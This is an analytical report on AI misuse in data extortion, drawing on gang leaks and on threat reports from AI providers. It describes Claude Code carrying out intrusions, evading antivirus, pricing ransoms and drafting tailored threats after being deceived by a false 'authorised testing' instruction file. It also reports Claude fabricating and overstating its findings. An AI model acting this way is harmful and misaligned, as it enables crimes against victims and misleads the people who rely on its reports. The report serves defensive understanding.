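# AI in the extortion phase of cyberattacks: sorting stolen data, setting ransoms and writing threats

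## How data extortion works, and how AI cyber skills are tested

Data extortion is the crime of copying an organisation's files and demanding money to keep them private. It grew out of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker can unlock them. At first attackers only locked the files, so a victim with good backups could ignore the threat. The first ransomware leak site, a public web page where a gang threatens to post the data of anyone who refuses to pay, appeared in 2019. About 80 groups had set up such sites by the time *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied the Conti gang's business.

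In double extortion, a gang encrypts a victim's systems and also threatens to publish stolen data. Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime news site, explained in its series on the Conti gang that the victim then faces two ransom demands, one for the decryption key and one for a promise to destroy the stolen copies. A company that can restore its systems from backups doesn't need the key but may still pay to keep the data from being published. In data-only extortion, the gang steals data and threatens to publish it without encrypting the victim's systems.

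Encryption is becoming less common in extortion attacks, though most of the cases Unit 42 sees still involve it. *Out of the Crypt*, a report by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts the share at 78% in 2025, down from near or above 90% between 2021 and 2024. Other sources show a similar shift, but their figures vary widely. According to Unit 42, Google reported that data theft and extortion rose from about 2% in 2020 to 15% in 2025. The cyber insurer Resilience put extortion-only incidents at 49% in the first half of 2025 and 65% in the second. These figures are so far apart that they probably don't measure the same thing, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

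Unit 42 attributes the decline to better backups, security software that interrupts encryption, faster copying of data, and regulation. A company that must report a breach within 72 hours under European privacy law, and then faces fines and lawsuits, has reasons to pay even if its machines aren't locked. GuidePoint Security's analysts follow ransom negotiations, and its *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) adds that a gang that skips encryption doesn't have to maintain locking software or manage keys.

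When a gang steals files without encrypting them, its leverage depends more on what they contain. It has to know, or appear to know, what in them would hurt the victim if published, whereas a gang that has shut down a factory with encryption can demand a ransom without reading any documents.

### One attack, stage by stage

In February 2025 someone leaked about 200,000 internal messages from Black Basta, a mostly Russian-speaking gang with former Conti members at its core. *Black Basta Leak* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, uses the messages to reconstruct the attack on an Australian firm, ZircoDATA, almost day by day.

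On 24 January 2024 a seller on a criminal forum auctioned remote access to a company that matched ZircoDATA's description. Bidding opened at $1,500 and closed the same day. On 5 February a Black Basta member posted ZircoDATA login details in the gang's chat, with a link to the company's profile on ZoomInfo, a commercial database of firms' revenue and staff. More passwords followed within two hours. Six hours later another member reposted the message with the word "DONE". By 8 February the gang was discussing the post it would write to threaten the victim.

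The intrusion phase covers everything up to and including the theft of the data. The attackers find a way in, gain privileges, move through the network and copy files out. The extortion phase is everything they do afterwards to get paid. They sort the files for whatever is valuable or damaging (data triage), decide how much to demand (ransom pricing), write the notes and threats (extortion messaging), and negotiate. Some gangs also encrypt the victim's files, typically once the copies are out, so encryption falls on the boundary between the two phases.

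The break-in at ZircoDATA took about three days from the first message in the chat, and the extortion phase lasted another two weeks. Negotiations had probably failed by 22 February, when Black Basta listed the company on its leak site and claimed to have 395 gigabytes of data. The stolen data included 4,000 documents from a Melbourne hospital, some of them records of family violence and sexual support clinics. KELA used the timing and matching descriptions to infer parts of this sequence, including that the gang bought the auctioned access and finished copying the data by 8 February.

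ZircoDATA's attackers published its data. *Behind the Curtains of the Ransomware Economy* (Check Point Research, 2022) uses leaked chats to reconstruct the usual steps Conti took to get paid. Conti staff picked out the most sensitive files, placed them in a hidden post on the leak site and threatened to make the post public. They often offered a 20 to 25% discount for payment within days. They then negotiated, frequently with a professional the victim had hired. If the talks stalled, Conti published a small part of the files. In the end, the two sides either reached an agreement or Conti published everything. According to Krebs on Security, a countdown timer ran throughout.

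The pattern has continued. The Gentlemen, a gang that emerged in mid-2025, had its own data leaked in May 2026. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes one negotiation from the leak, in which the attackers first demanded $250,000 and settled for $190,000.

### Who does the work

Many gangs divide the work through ransomware-as-a-service. A core group, the operators, supplies the malicious software and runs the leak site. Affiliates carry out the attacks and keep most of the money. In the split payments that Gray and colleagues traced on the Bitcoin ledger, Conti's core group most often kept 20%, though its share ranged from 5% to 40%. The administrator of another gang, The Gentlemen, takes 10%.

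Under this arrangement, the people who broke in usually handle the extortion too. In The Gentlemen's operation, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), the ransom note carries the affiliate's contact details, the payment goes to the affiliate's wallet, and the administrator sends any victim who writes to him back to the affiliate. Some gangs leave less to their affiliates. Techzine's *Leaked LockBit chats reveal how professional ransomware group operates* reports that members of LockBit, another large ransomware-as-a-service gang, refer in the chats to "the boss" who makes the final decisions.

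Conti and Black Basta looked more like firms. One Conti manager's payroll, which Gray and colleagues reproduce, lists 81 people paid a total of about $146,000 a month, including $9,000 for a four-person "osint intelligence team". OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is research in public and commercial sources. The team probably didn't work full-time on setting ransoms, since Conti also used such research to work out which of its thousands of hacked computers were inside large companies.

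Black Basta had a specialist for the extortion phase, and Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025) traces his work through the group's chats. "Tinker", whose title was data analyst, researched victims, found the most sensitive material in their stolen data and negotiated with them, as he had done at Conti. His boss, "gg", made the final decision on the ransom amount. In March 2024, gg told him to go through a victim's financial papers because gg wanted an analyst who would "corner them with the information we have".

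### Sorting, pricing and persuading by hand

A person can't read 395 gigabytes of stolen files, but can search them for revealing words, or open the folders with promising names and sample what is inside. The Gentlemen's toolkit included a program that searches shared drives for sensitive strings and documents. In January 2022, Conti sent one victim a message, quoted by Krebs on Security, that gave the size of the theft as more than 180 gigabytes. It also listed a few headings, such as human resources, accounting and corporate debt, which is roughly what anyone could learn from a list of folder names.

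Sorters looked for some documents mainly to help set the ransom. Conti's staff searched for bank records to see how much cash the victim had, and for insurance policies because an insured victim was more likely to pay. Krebs on Security describes a case in which a negotiator friendly with the gang told Conti the most the victim's board would pay, then asked it to check the stolen documents for insurance and bank statements so that he could bargain for more.

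The time triage took is much harder to establish. In *AI-Powered Ransomware*, a write-up for the SANS training institute, DeGrazia says that work which took dedicated "data warehouse managers" weeks now takes AI hours, but offers no data for either figure. In the ZircoDATA case, if KELA has the sequence right, Black Basta publicly listed the victim fourteen days after finishing the theft. Negotiation and any triage that shaped the threat had to fit within that period. Gangs presumably stop sorting once they have enough material to frighten someone.

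Conti and Black Basta used a victim's revenue as the starting point for setting a ransom. Conti took its revenue estimates from ZoomInfo and DNB, a similar database. In October 2021 a Conti member told his manager that the group urgently needed subscriptions to ZoomInfo and Crunchbase, another company database, for their details on earnings, insurance and executives. GuidePoint Security still describes this kind of lookup as common practice in 2026. In the examples that Check Point Research collected from the 2022 Conti leak, the opening demand averaged 2.82% of annual revenue, with smaller percentages for bigger companies. Black Basta aimed for 1 to 3%.

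Black Basta's members often looked up a company before breaking into it. KELA found that they had shared the ZoomInfo profiles of at least 368 companies. About 42 of these later appeared as confirmed victims, on average some 75 days after they were first mentioned. A gang may therefore have a rough price in mind before it steals anything, and then use the stolen files to correct it.

One of tinker's cases suggests how large the correction could be. The victim was a Canadian real estate company with revenue of about $103 million, so the rule of thumb would have put the opening demand between $1 million and $3 million. The company offered $400,000. Tinker, who had studied its finances, argued that this was close to its limit because reported revenue often includes the full value of multi-year contracts and so overstates the money available. Gg still wanted $500,000, but the victim agreed to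 $400,000, about 0.4% of revenue.

LockBit raised one demand to $4.5 million after discovering that the victim had $5 million of insurance cover, according to Techzine. Revenue can be a poor guide to how urgently a victim needs to end an attack. In a chat reported by KELA, one member of The Gentlemen told a colleague that a utility with $20 million in revenue could be a better target than a manufacturer with $200 million if disruption would put more pressure on the utility.

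The gangs used templates to pressure victims, but also put in a good deal of human effort. Their ransom notes were standard texts. The Gentlemen's administrator drafted a follow-up letter that he could adapt to any company, warning that refusing to pay would bring regulatory trouble, damage its reputation and lose it business. For one British software consultancy, he wrote a tailored letter that relied on European privacy law. Conti harassed board members and investors, and tinker recalled working there alongside a team of callers and spammers. One Conti member offered colleagues the services of a journalist who would help intimidate a victim for 5% of the payout.

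Negotiators behaved very differently, even within one gang. Forescout, a security company that examined the LockBit chats, found that one affiliate stayed cooperative with three Asian victims despite the language barrier and closed two deals, while a beginner flooded the inboxes and phones of two American financial institutions.

Conti was also short of staff. It could have hundreds of victims at once, and Check Point Research found that its negotiating team was overloaded. This was one reason the gang cared about setting a realistic opening price, which closed cases sooner. Software that could read stolen files and draft replies would have helped such a team, though the chats don't show how much.

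These accounts are based on leaks, which are incomplete. Gray and colleagues note that Conti talked to victims mainly through a separate portal, so its internal logs mention ransom payments only in passing. But they found no internal inconsistencies in the logs, and the gaps match known police action against the gang. The broad division of work is therefore well supported, but the hours spent on each task are mostly a guess.

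### The vocabulary of AI testing

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, write and reason about documents and code. The same model can summarise a contract, draft an email in German or find a flaw in a program. A criminal could therefore use it in either phase of an attack.

An AI agent is an LLM with tools that let it carry out a series of steps. It can run a command, look at the result and choose what to do next, so a person only has to set the goal and perhaps check in occasionally. The tools might be a command line and a network scanner in a cyberattack, or just a way to open and search files in triage.

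A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle of the kind used in contests between human hackers. The examiner hides a string of characters, called the flag, behind a weakness, such as a deliberate fault in a website. The solver scores by finding the flag. Marking needs no judgement, only a check that the answer matches the flag.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a person or an AI agent attempts a multi-step attack. The attacker may have to break into one machine, find a password there, use it to get into the next, and work towards a final target. Testers score how far the attacker gets. A range is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is, because an early failure blocks every later step.

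Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the means otherwise available, so it depends on the attacker. Tinker could already read a balance sheet, so a model that reads one equally well might save him time without making him better at it. Two affiliates who are good at break-ins but bad at accounting could gain a great deal from the same model. Researchers can estimate uplift by giving two similar groups the same task, with AI available to only one of them, and comparing the results.

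Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and cyber ranges mostly test whether AI can break into systems, so they may not show how much it helps criminals get paid. At ZircoDATA, for example, Black Basta had apparently finished the break-in by 8 February 2024, when it had hundreds of gigabytes of other people's files but had not received any money.

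## What AI companies reported in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had given an AI agent much of the work that tinker did by hand at Black Basta. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) labels the operation GTG-2002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's term for people it has found misusing AI. The operator used Claude Code, an agent for programmers that can run commands on a computer, to carry out data-only extortion. The attacks may have hit at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

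Claude Code did much of the work of breaking in. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to reach a company's network remotely, and identified vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it located important servers, collected passwords and helped the operator gain privileges and move to other machines. It disguised the operator's tools as ordinary Microsoft programs to evade antivirus software, and offered new disguises when the first ones failed. It then copied the data out of the network.

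### From stolen records to a ransom note

The victims included a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution. Claude extracted thousands of individual records from their files, including Social Security numbers, bank details and medical information. It also found documents covered by ITAR, the American export rules for military technology. Anthropic says Claude then organised the data by how the operator could make money from it, handling several victims at once. Conti's message of January 2022 had cited little more than folder names, but Claude was taking figures from inside the files.

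Claude analysed the stolen financial data to work out how much ransom to demand, though Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation. Anthropic's example of Claude's output lists an organisation's budget, cash holdings, assets, investments and endowment, which is roughly what Conti's staff hoped to learn from bank records. The example doesn't include insurance, which Conti and LockBit both cared about.

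The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but Anthropic says in its summary of the case that ransom demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. Perhaps the operator made the larger demands outside the notes, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference or list the individual demands.

Under Black Basta's rule of asking for 1 to 3% of revenue, a $500,000 demand would suit a company with revenue of about $17 million to $50 million, and a $75,000 demand one with $2.5 million to $7.5 million. If the victims were about that size, Claude's reading of their accounts led to much the same ransom as looking up their revenue on ZoomInfo would have. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it did without the victims' revenue figures.

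Claude also wrote what the operation called "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from each victim. The published example concerns an organisation that depends on donors. It starts with an inventory of the organisation's finances, its salaries by department, and its donors' contact details and giving histories. Four options follow:

- Demand money from the organisation, threatening to disclose salaries, sell the donor data and report it to regulators.
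- Sell the data to other criminals, with an estimated price for each kind.
- Blackmail major donors one at a time by threatening to reveal their donations.
- Start with the organisation, sell the data if it refuses, and pursue the donors at the same time.

The example recommends working in phases, beginning with the organisation, and includes a timeline for payment.

A plan like this could change how a criminal negotiates. Conti's usual last resort was to publish the files, which hurt the victim but brought in no money from that victim. If the operator of GTG-2002 really could sell the data, they could more easily turn down a low offer. The example plan includes a probability of success for direct extortion and describes the income from selling data as guaranteed. Anthropic gives no indication that either estimate was based on evidence, and a language model can produce a probability without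 any.

The ransom notes were alarming-looking web pages. Claude Code built them into the start-up process of the victims' machines, so they appeared when someone switched on a computer. Each note included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, along with threats based on its industry's regulations. It also had a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, penalties that increased in steps, and a contact address created for that victim.

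Anthropic's longest example is a note addressed by name to the executives of a defence contractor. The note lists contract numbers, weapons specifications, employees' tax records and the failure rates in the company's quality-control files. It threatens to send the material to export-control agencies, tax authorities, competitors, foreign manufacturers and newspapers. It demands a six-figure sum and describes this as a fraction of what the company would otherwise lose.

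Criminals had written tailored threats before, as The Gentlemen's administrator did for a British company. But tailoring a threat takes time and requires knowing which regulator the victim fears. A hospital and a weapons supplier answer to different regulators under different laws, and a model trained on text about both can write threats to either. Anthropic reported that every victim in GTG-2002 got its own extortion strategy.

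### What the operator specified and what Claude decided

Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions, called CLAUDE.md, each time it works on a project. The operator's file falsely described the work as authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. It also included attack methods, a scheme for prioritising targets and a request that Claude communicate in Russian.

Anthropic published a reconstruction of the file. Nearly all of its headings concern the intrusion phase, including VPN connections, finding user accounts, stealing passwords and a seven-step checklist for each new network. No heading covers reading a victim's financial records, setting a ransom or writing the note. Anthropic describes the file as a guide to the operator's preferences and says Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands.

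The operator decided to extort people and chose the general form of the crime. A reconstructed summary of the operator's requests includes turning access into cryptocurrency or black-market sales, searching senior staff's computers, setting up anonymous channels for extortion and moving on to the next victim. Claude supplied the arguments and suggested the amounts. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operator changed an amount or rewrote a note.

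The operator filled the file with password-stealing techniques and so knew something about breaking into networks. If they left pricing and persuasion to Claude without detailed instructions, the extortion phase may be where Claude supplied skills they lacked. But Anthropic's reconstruction of the file is abbreviated and may omit such instructions.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's independence differ. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview quoted by OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months after the August report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. Both can be true, since a person can direct an agent through every stage of a crime.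 Klein's phrase therefore doesn't show that Claude set ransoms unsupervised.

### Sorting stolen data for other purposes

The August report includes a second case of data triage, this time without a ransom. Someone on xss.is, a Russian-language criminal forum, demonstrated a system that used Claude to read stealer logs. A stealer log is a bundle of files containing saved passwords, browsing records and other personal data that a malicious program called an infostealer has copied from an infected computer. Criminals trade these logs in bulk. The system relied on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data.

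The system sorted the websites a victim visited into categories such as social media, games and the dark web. It ranked them by number of visits and built a profile of the victim's habits and interests. Anthropic believed this let criminals choose which victims to pursue first.

This system ranked people, whereas GTG-2002 sorted an organisation's documents. It might help someone find a person worth blackmailing, but Anthropic describes no attack that used the profiles, and a demonstration on a forum is partly an advertisement. Anthropic also carelessly credits the actor with refining "evasion techniques", in a sentence that appears word for word in an unrelated case about a malware developer.

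In September 2025 Anthropic detected a more elaborate operation, an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Claude worked most independently once it reached the data. At one technology company, the group directed it to query databases, extract the contents, identify proprietary information and categorise what it found by intelligence value. In Anthropic's account of one database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, mapped the database, extracted account details and password hashes, and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. Then it sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness and wrote a summary. A human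 operator reviewed the findings and approved the final list of data to take.

The whole sequence took Claude two to six hours and the human five to twenty minutes. These figures are firmer than DeGrazia's unsupported claim that AI had cut triage from weeks to hours, but they don't measure triage alone, because Claude's hours include the theft as well as the sorting. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed. As evidence that Claude was reading the stolen material, Anthropic says far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggests it was analyzing data more than writing explanations for people.

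Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", according to Anthropic. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Mistaking public information for a secret is a triage error that could be a bigger problem for an extortionist than for a spy, because a threat to publish something already public has no force. A note based on invented documents could also fail once the victim asks for proof, such as the sample files offered in the example note to the defence contractor. But a false claim might still frighten a company that doesn't yet know what it has lost. Anthropic mentions no such errors in GTG-2002 and gives no error rate for GTG-1002. Measuring one would require a laboratory test in which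 the right answers are known.

Other groups have tried to make stolen personal data searchable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attempt by APT42, a hacking group backed by the Iranian government, to build a "Data Processing Agent" with Google's Gemini model. The agent was meant to turn requests in ordinary language into database queries. APT42 gave Gemini the structure of several kinds of personal data and wanted to link phone numbers to their owners, track a person's travel and list people who share an attribute. Google disabled the accounts. The report describes only an attempt, so the agent may never have worked properly.

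Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, in the spring of 2026, used Claude in attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks, and built a search engine for the stolen data. It held tens of millions of rows, combining data from these break-ins with older leaks that included national health identifiers. The software standardized identity and phone numbers to match records from different sources. The hacktivist published the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

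The motive was political, and Anthropic reports no demand for money. But an extortionist blackmailing donors one at a time, as the GTG-2002 profit plan proposed, would need to match names to addresses and embarrassing facts in much the same way. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform.

### Extortion in later cases

Two of the later cases in Anthropic's 2026 report did involve ransoms. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. It included hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They then posted the stolen data on a public website to pressure the company to pay.

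Some of the affiliates attacked companies that supply software to other businesses. In one breach, they extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the supplier's customers. This gives attackers more leverage, because they can threaten to leak or sell the customers' data as well as the supplier's, which Anthropic says they often do. One attacker also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims through bug bounties, which companies pay to researchers who report security flaws.

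The other case involves GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or by selling it on criminal forums. Anthropic doesn't explain how the actor arrived at these figures.

In both cases Anthropic describes AI finding credentials, exploring networks and extracting data. It doesn't describe Claude setting a ransom or writing a threat, though it did for GTG-2002. It says people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including choosing targets, reviewing results and turning findings into money. The criminals may not have trusted AI with the ransom, or they may have done this part of the work where Anthropic couldn't see it.

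Anthropic's view of the economics also changed. In August 2025 it said that Claude's plans "maximized pressure on victims". A year later it said that AI autonomy lowers the cost of each attack while leaving the potential payoffs "largely unchanged". If that is right, criminals gain mainly by attacking more organisations, including small ones that weren't previously worth attacking. A model that wrote more frightening notes or set better prices would raise the payoff from each victim, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have seen this. It also gives no payment data to support its economic argument.

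A broader sample also suggests that attackers use AI more in the earlier stages of attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Exfiltration (copying data out of a network) and impact (harm such as encrypting or destroying data) each made up 2.8% of the observations.

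The 2.8% figures may make late-stage use look rarer than it was, because they are shares of observations, while the 69% is a share of accounts. An account that used Claude for fifteen early techniques and one kind of exfiltration adds sixteen observations, only one of which is exfiltration. Of the accounts, 55.9% had used AI to collect data from local systems, and 22.5% had used it at the stages of gaining privileges and causing impact.

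ATT&CK also fits the extortion phase poorly, because it mainly describes what attackers do to computers. Guru and colleagues don't report separate totals for reading stolen accounts, setting a ransom or writing a ransom note, so a criminal could spend a week on such work with Claude and barely show up in the results. The study is therefore good evidence that criminals use AI heavily to prepare attacks, but it provides little evidence about how they use it after a theft.

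Google's reports contain no close match for GTG-2002 either. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group grouped the AI tools on sale in criminal forums by advertised use: fake images, malware, phishing, research, technical support and exploiting vulnerabilities. No category covered ransom negotiation, which suggests that sellers were not prominently marketing tools for it. Google did find one program in real attacks, QUIETVAULT, that used AI tools already installed on a victim's machine to search for further passwords and keys. This is a kind of sorting, but its purpose was to gain access rather than to find documents that would embarrass the victim.

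The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 reported productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. The May 2026 edition reported that a criminal group had a previously unknown software flaw to exploit, which Google believes the group found with AI. It also reported that attackers tried extortion after compromising AI software, but Google doesn't attribute the extortion to an AI model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google described in September 2026 AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, which is also part of the intrusion phase.

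OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to get money from young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT manually to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. Extortion messaging also depends on keeping a stranger in conversation until they pay, so some of the skill would carry over. A ransom negotiation is harder, though, because the victim knows that a criminal is writing and has often hired a professional to reply.

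### What a provider can see

An AI company can read what a criminal asked its model for and what the model produced, while investigators who arrive after an attack usually have only the results. When Google concluded that criminals had used AI to write an exploit, it relied on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google didn't think its own model was involved, so it had no conversation to consult. In GTG-2002, Anthropic could see Claude analysing financial files and then writing a ransom note that cited them. The case is therefore strong evidence that a criminal used AI to sort stolen data, set ransoms and write threats in a real operation.

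AI companies can see much less of an extortion attempt once the ransom note is written, because the victim reads it somewhere else, negotiates through another channel and may pay into a Bitcoin wallet. Anthropic doesn't report any payments in GTG-2002, so the operator may have earned nothing. It also doesn't say how many of the 17 organisations received a demand, replied to one or hired a negotiator.

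Anthropic says that Claude was "calculating optimal ransom amounts". For the criminal, the optimal demand is the one that brings in the most money on average, which depends on both the amount and the chance that the victim pays. If a victim has a 50% chance of paying $200,000 and a 10% chance of paying $500,000, the smaller demand is worth $100,000 on average and the larger one $50,000. Finding the optimal amount therefore requires some idea of how likely victims are to pay different amounts, and a balance sheet shows only what they could afford. Nobody compared Claude's amounts with any outcomes, or with the percentages of revenue that Conti and Black Basta used.

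Anthropic labels the instruction file, the profit plan and the ransom notes in its report as simulated, presumably to protect the victims and to avoid giving other criminals a template. Readers can learn from these examples what kinds of information the originals contained, but not whether the originals were persuasive or accurate.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel activity it found, and it says in its 2026 report that they "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues selected accounts that had left enough detail to classify. Neither source can therefore show how many extortionists use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, but suggests that its cases probably reflect how criminals use other companies' models.

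OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a growing number of actors appeared to use several AI models, and that they tended to add AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again warned that an operation may use different models at different points. An extortionist could break in with one company's agent and write the threats with another's, or with a downloaded model that no company monitors. Stolen access makes the activity even harder to trace. Some ShinyHunters affiliates ran their attacks through a victim's AI account, so the activity appeared under the account owner's name.

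Extortion work is probably harder to notice than hacking. An account that scans thousands of VPN gateways looks suspicious, but a finance department might also upload financial statements and ask how much cash the organisation could raise in a week. GTG-2002 used the same agent for hacking and extortion, which may be why Anthropic could see the extortion phase. A criminal who used Claude only after the theft would be easier to miss, so the small number of published cases is weak evidence that such use is rare.

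### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic banned the accounts behind GTG-2002 and shared technical indicators with partners so they could look for the same activity. It also began developing a classifier to flag this type of operation automatically, along with a second detection method. The August report gives no results for either.

After GTG-1002, Anthropic banned more accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. The campaign had been hard to detect by checking one request at a time, because the operators split their attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and told Claude that they worked for security firms. The scale and persistence of the activity eventually exposed them.

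By June 2026 Anthropic had given its most capable models safeguards that block prohibited requests as they arrive. Guru and colleagues give ransomware development and mass data exfiltration as examples of such requests, but an extortionist who already has the files doesn't need to ask for either.

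## What negotiators saw and what criminals claimed

A negotiator working for the victim sees part of the extortion process that Anthropic couldn't see in GTG-2002. The negotiator reads the threats as they arrive, answers them and often learns whether the victim paid, but can't see the criminal's computer and has to guess from the messages whether AI helped write them.

This evidence falls into three grades. Observed evidence is a message, transcript or leaked file that a negotiator, lawyer or researcher saw firsthand. Inferred evidence is a conclusion they drew from that material, usually that AI helped produce it. Claimed evidence is whatever criminals say about themselves on leak sites, in advertisements and in emails to journalists. Most of the cases mix the grades, typically because someone observed the threat and inferred that AI was involved.

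### FulcrumSec explains a database to its owner

FulcrumSec is a data-only extortion group active since about September 2025. It gets in with passwords and access keys companies have left exposed in code or cloud storage, then copies entire databases. *Fulcrumsec*, an entry on the leak-site monitor Ransomware.live, listed 30 victims by November 2026.

GuidePoint Security describes a negotiation over a highly complex production database, the kind a business runs on day to day. It doesn't name the victim, but the stolen records included loan histories and credit scores, which suggests a lender. The victim had apparently asked how the group could tell that records in several databases belonged to the same person.

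FulcrumSec answered by explaining how the stolen data fitted together. Some tables held an identifying number in readable form, next to names, birth dates and addresses. Each row also had a key that the company's engineers had used almost everywhere, so a single query could link a customer to their bank account or driving licence. Other tables stored the identifying number only as a hash, the output of a formula that is hard to reverse. But the number was short enough for the group to hash every possible value and look for matches. By its account, it could now assemble a full identity file on any customer, including, for hundreds of thousands of them, notes about the most difficult moments of their lives.

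After FulcrumSec's explanation, a company with hashed records could no longer assure itself or its regulator that much of the stolen data was useless to anyone else. According to GuidePoint, the group used its knowledge of the data to justify the ransom and had little reason to lower it. Victims can argue more easily with a gang that bases its ransom on a revenue figure, because they can dispute the figure.

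If GuidePoint is right, AI sorted the stolen data and wrote the extortion messages in this case. There is no evidence that it set the ransom. GuidePoint doesn't disclose the amount, how the group chose it or whether the victim paid.

GuidePoint inferred that an LLM had done the analysis for three reasons. The work was more complex than anything GuidePoint had known FulcrumSec to be capable of. The negotiation was too short for a person to make sense of such a database. And the group's English was clearer and more precise than GuidePoint expects from gangs of non-native speakers. GuidePoint also considered inside knowledge of the database and a long period of human effort as explanations, but found AI more likely.

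None of these reasons is conclusive. FulcrumSec told the victim that linking the records was trivial because nearly every table shared one key. If so, a good database engineer might have done it fairly quickly without AI. But the group enjoys belittling its victims' security, so it may have exaggerated how easy the work was. GuidePoint also saw more of the exchange than it published.

Whether quick replies suggest AI use depends on when the group started reading the stolen data. BushidoToken's *UK Cybercrime Journal* (2026) recounts FulcrumSec's claim that it broke into Arup, a British engineering firm, in September 2025 and waited until April 2026 to make contact because it needed that long to analyse the data. A gang that studies files for months before its first email can answer hard questions quickly once talks begin. The claim about Arup could be a boast, or an excuse for a delay with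 a simpler cause. GuidePoint found that the group didn't list victims regularly until late April 2026, so it may have been holding back several thefts. Still, seven months is a long time for a group that supposedly uses AI to read stolen files.

Clear English is the weakest evidence that FulcrumSec used AI. GuidePoint's own profile of the group mentions its British spellings and western cultural references, and suggests that its members may include English speakers, who could write clearly without help.

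The exchange GuidePoint printed is also a re-creation, with placeholders for the identifiers and most of the numbers. This protects the client but prevents outsiders from checking the original wording for signs of AI. The inference is still probably right, mainly because FulcrumSec had said months earlier that it was using a language model on a victim's data.

### Avnet, Novo Nordisk and the press pack

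That earlier victim was Avnet, an American electronics distributor, which confirmed a data leak. BornCity's *Electronics distributor Avnet confirms data leak (Sept. 2025)* (2025) examined samples and found customer records in plain text. FulcrumSec claimed to have 1.3 terabytes of compressed data, which would expand to between 7 and 12 terabytes.

The group also claimed to have found Avnet's OpenAI API keys, which let a company's software use OpenAI's models and charge the usage to its account. It said it used the keys to generate a report on the breach and to write scripts for exploring and copying the data. In a statement preserved by RansomLook, another site that records what gangs post, the group said it produced the report while the theft was still going on. If these claims are true, Avnet paid for the summary of its own stolen files, and the group began sorting the data before the intrusion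 ended.

FulcrumSec then gave the report to people who would spread it. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes the package received by vx-underground, a widely followed account that posts about malware. It contained a history of the group, its motives, a complete list of files, explanations and pictures of those files, and notes on the logo. Vx-underground said the group had done all the research and writing for it. Publicity adds to the pressure on a victim, and a reporter with a deadline is more likely to cover a breach that comes with a readable summary.

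Outsiders have therefore seen the report and the stolen records, but only FulcrumSec's claim links them to OpenAI's models. Usage records for the keys would settle the question. The group says it used the models for triage and messaging. Avnet apparently didn't pay, since the group was offering the data to a buyer after three weeks of negotiation.

On 11 June 2026 Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, announced that intruders had reached a limited number of its systems. Two days later FulcrumSec contacted DataBreaches.net, a news site that often corresponds with hackers. The site published *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid*. FulcrumSec had demanded $25 million and claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes of data, including data on five undisclosed drug programmes and a collection of the company's private AI models.

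According to Uren, FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.net that a team of AI agents had analysed the stolen models, and that it believed the data could save a competitor three to five years of development. This claim of AI triage helps justify the price, since $25 million looks cheap if the data would save a rival years of work.

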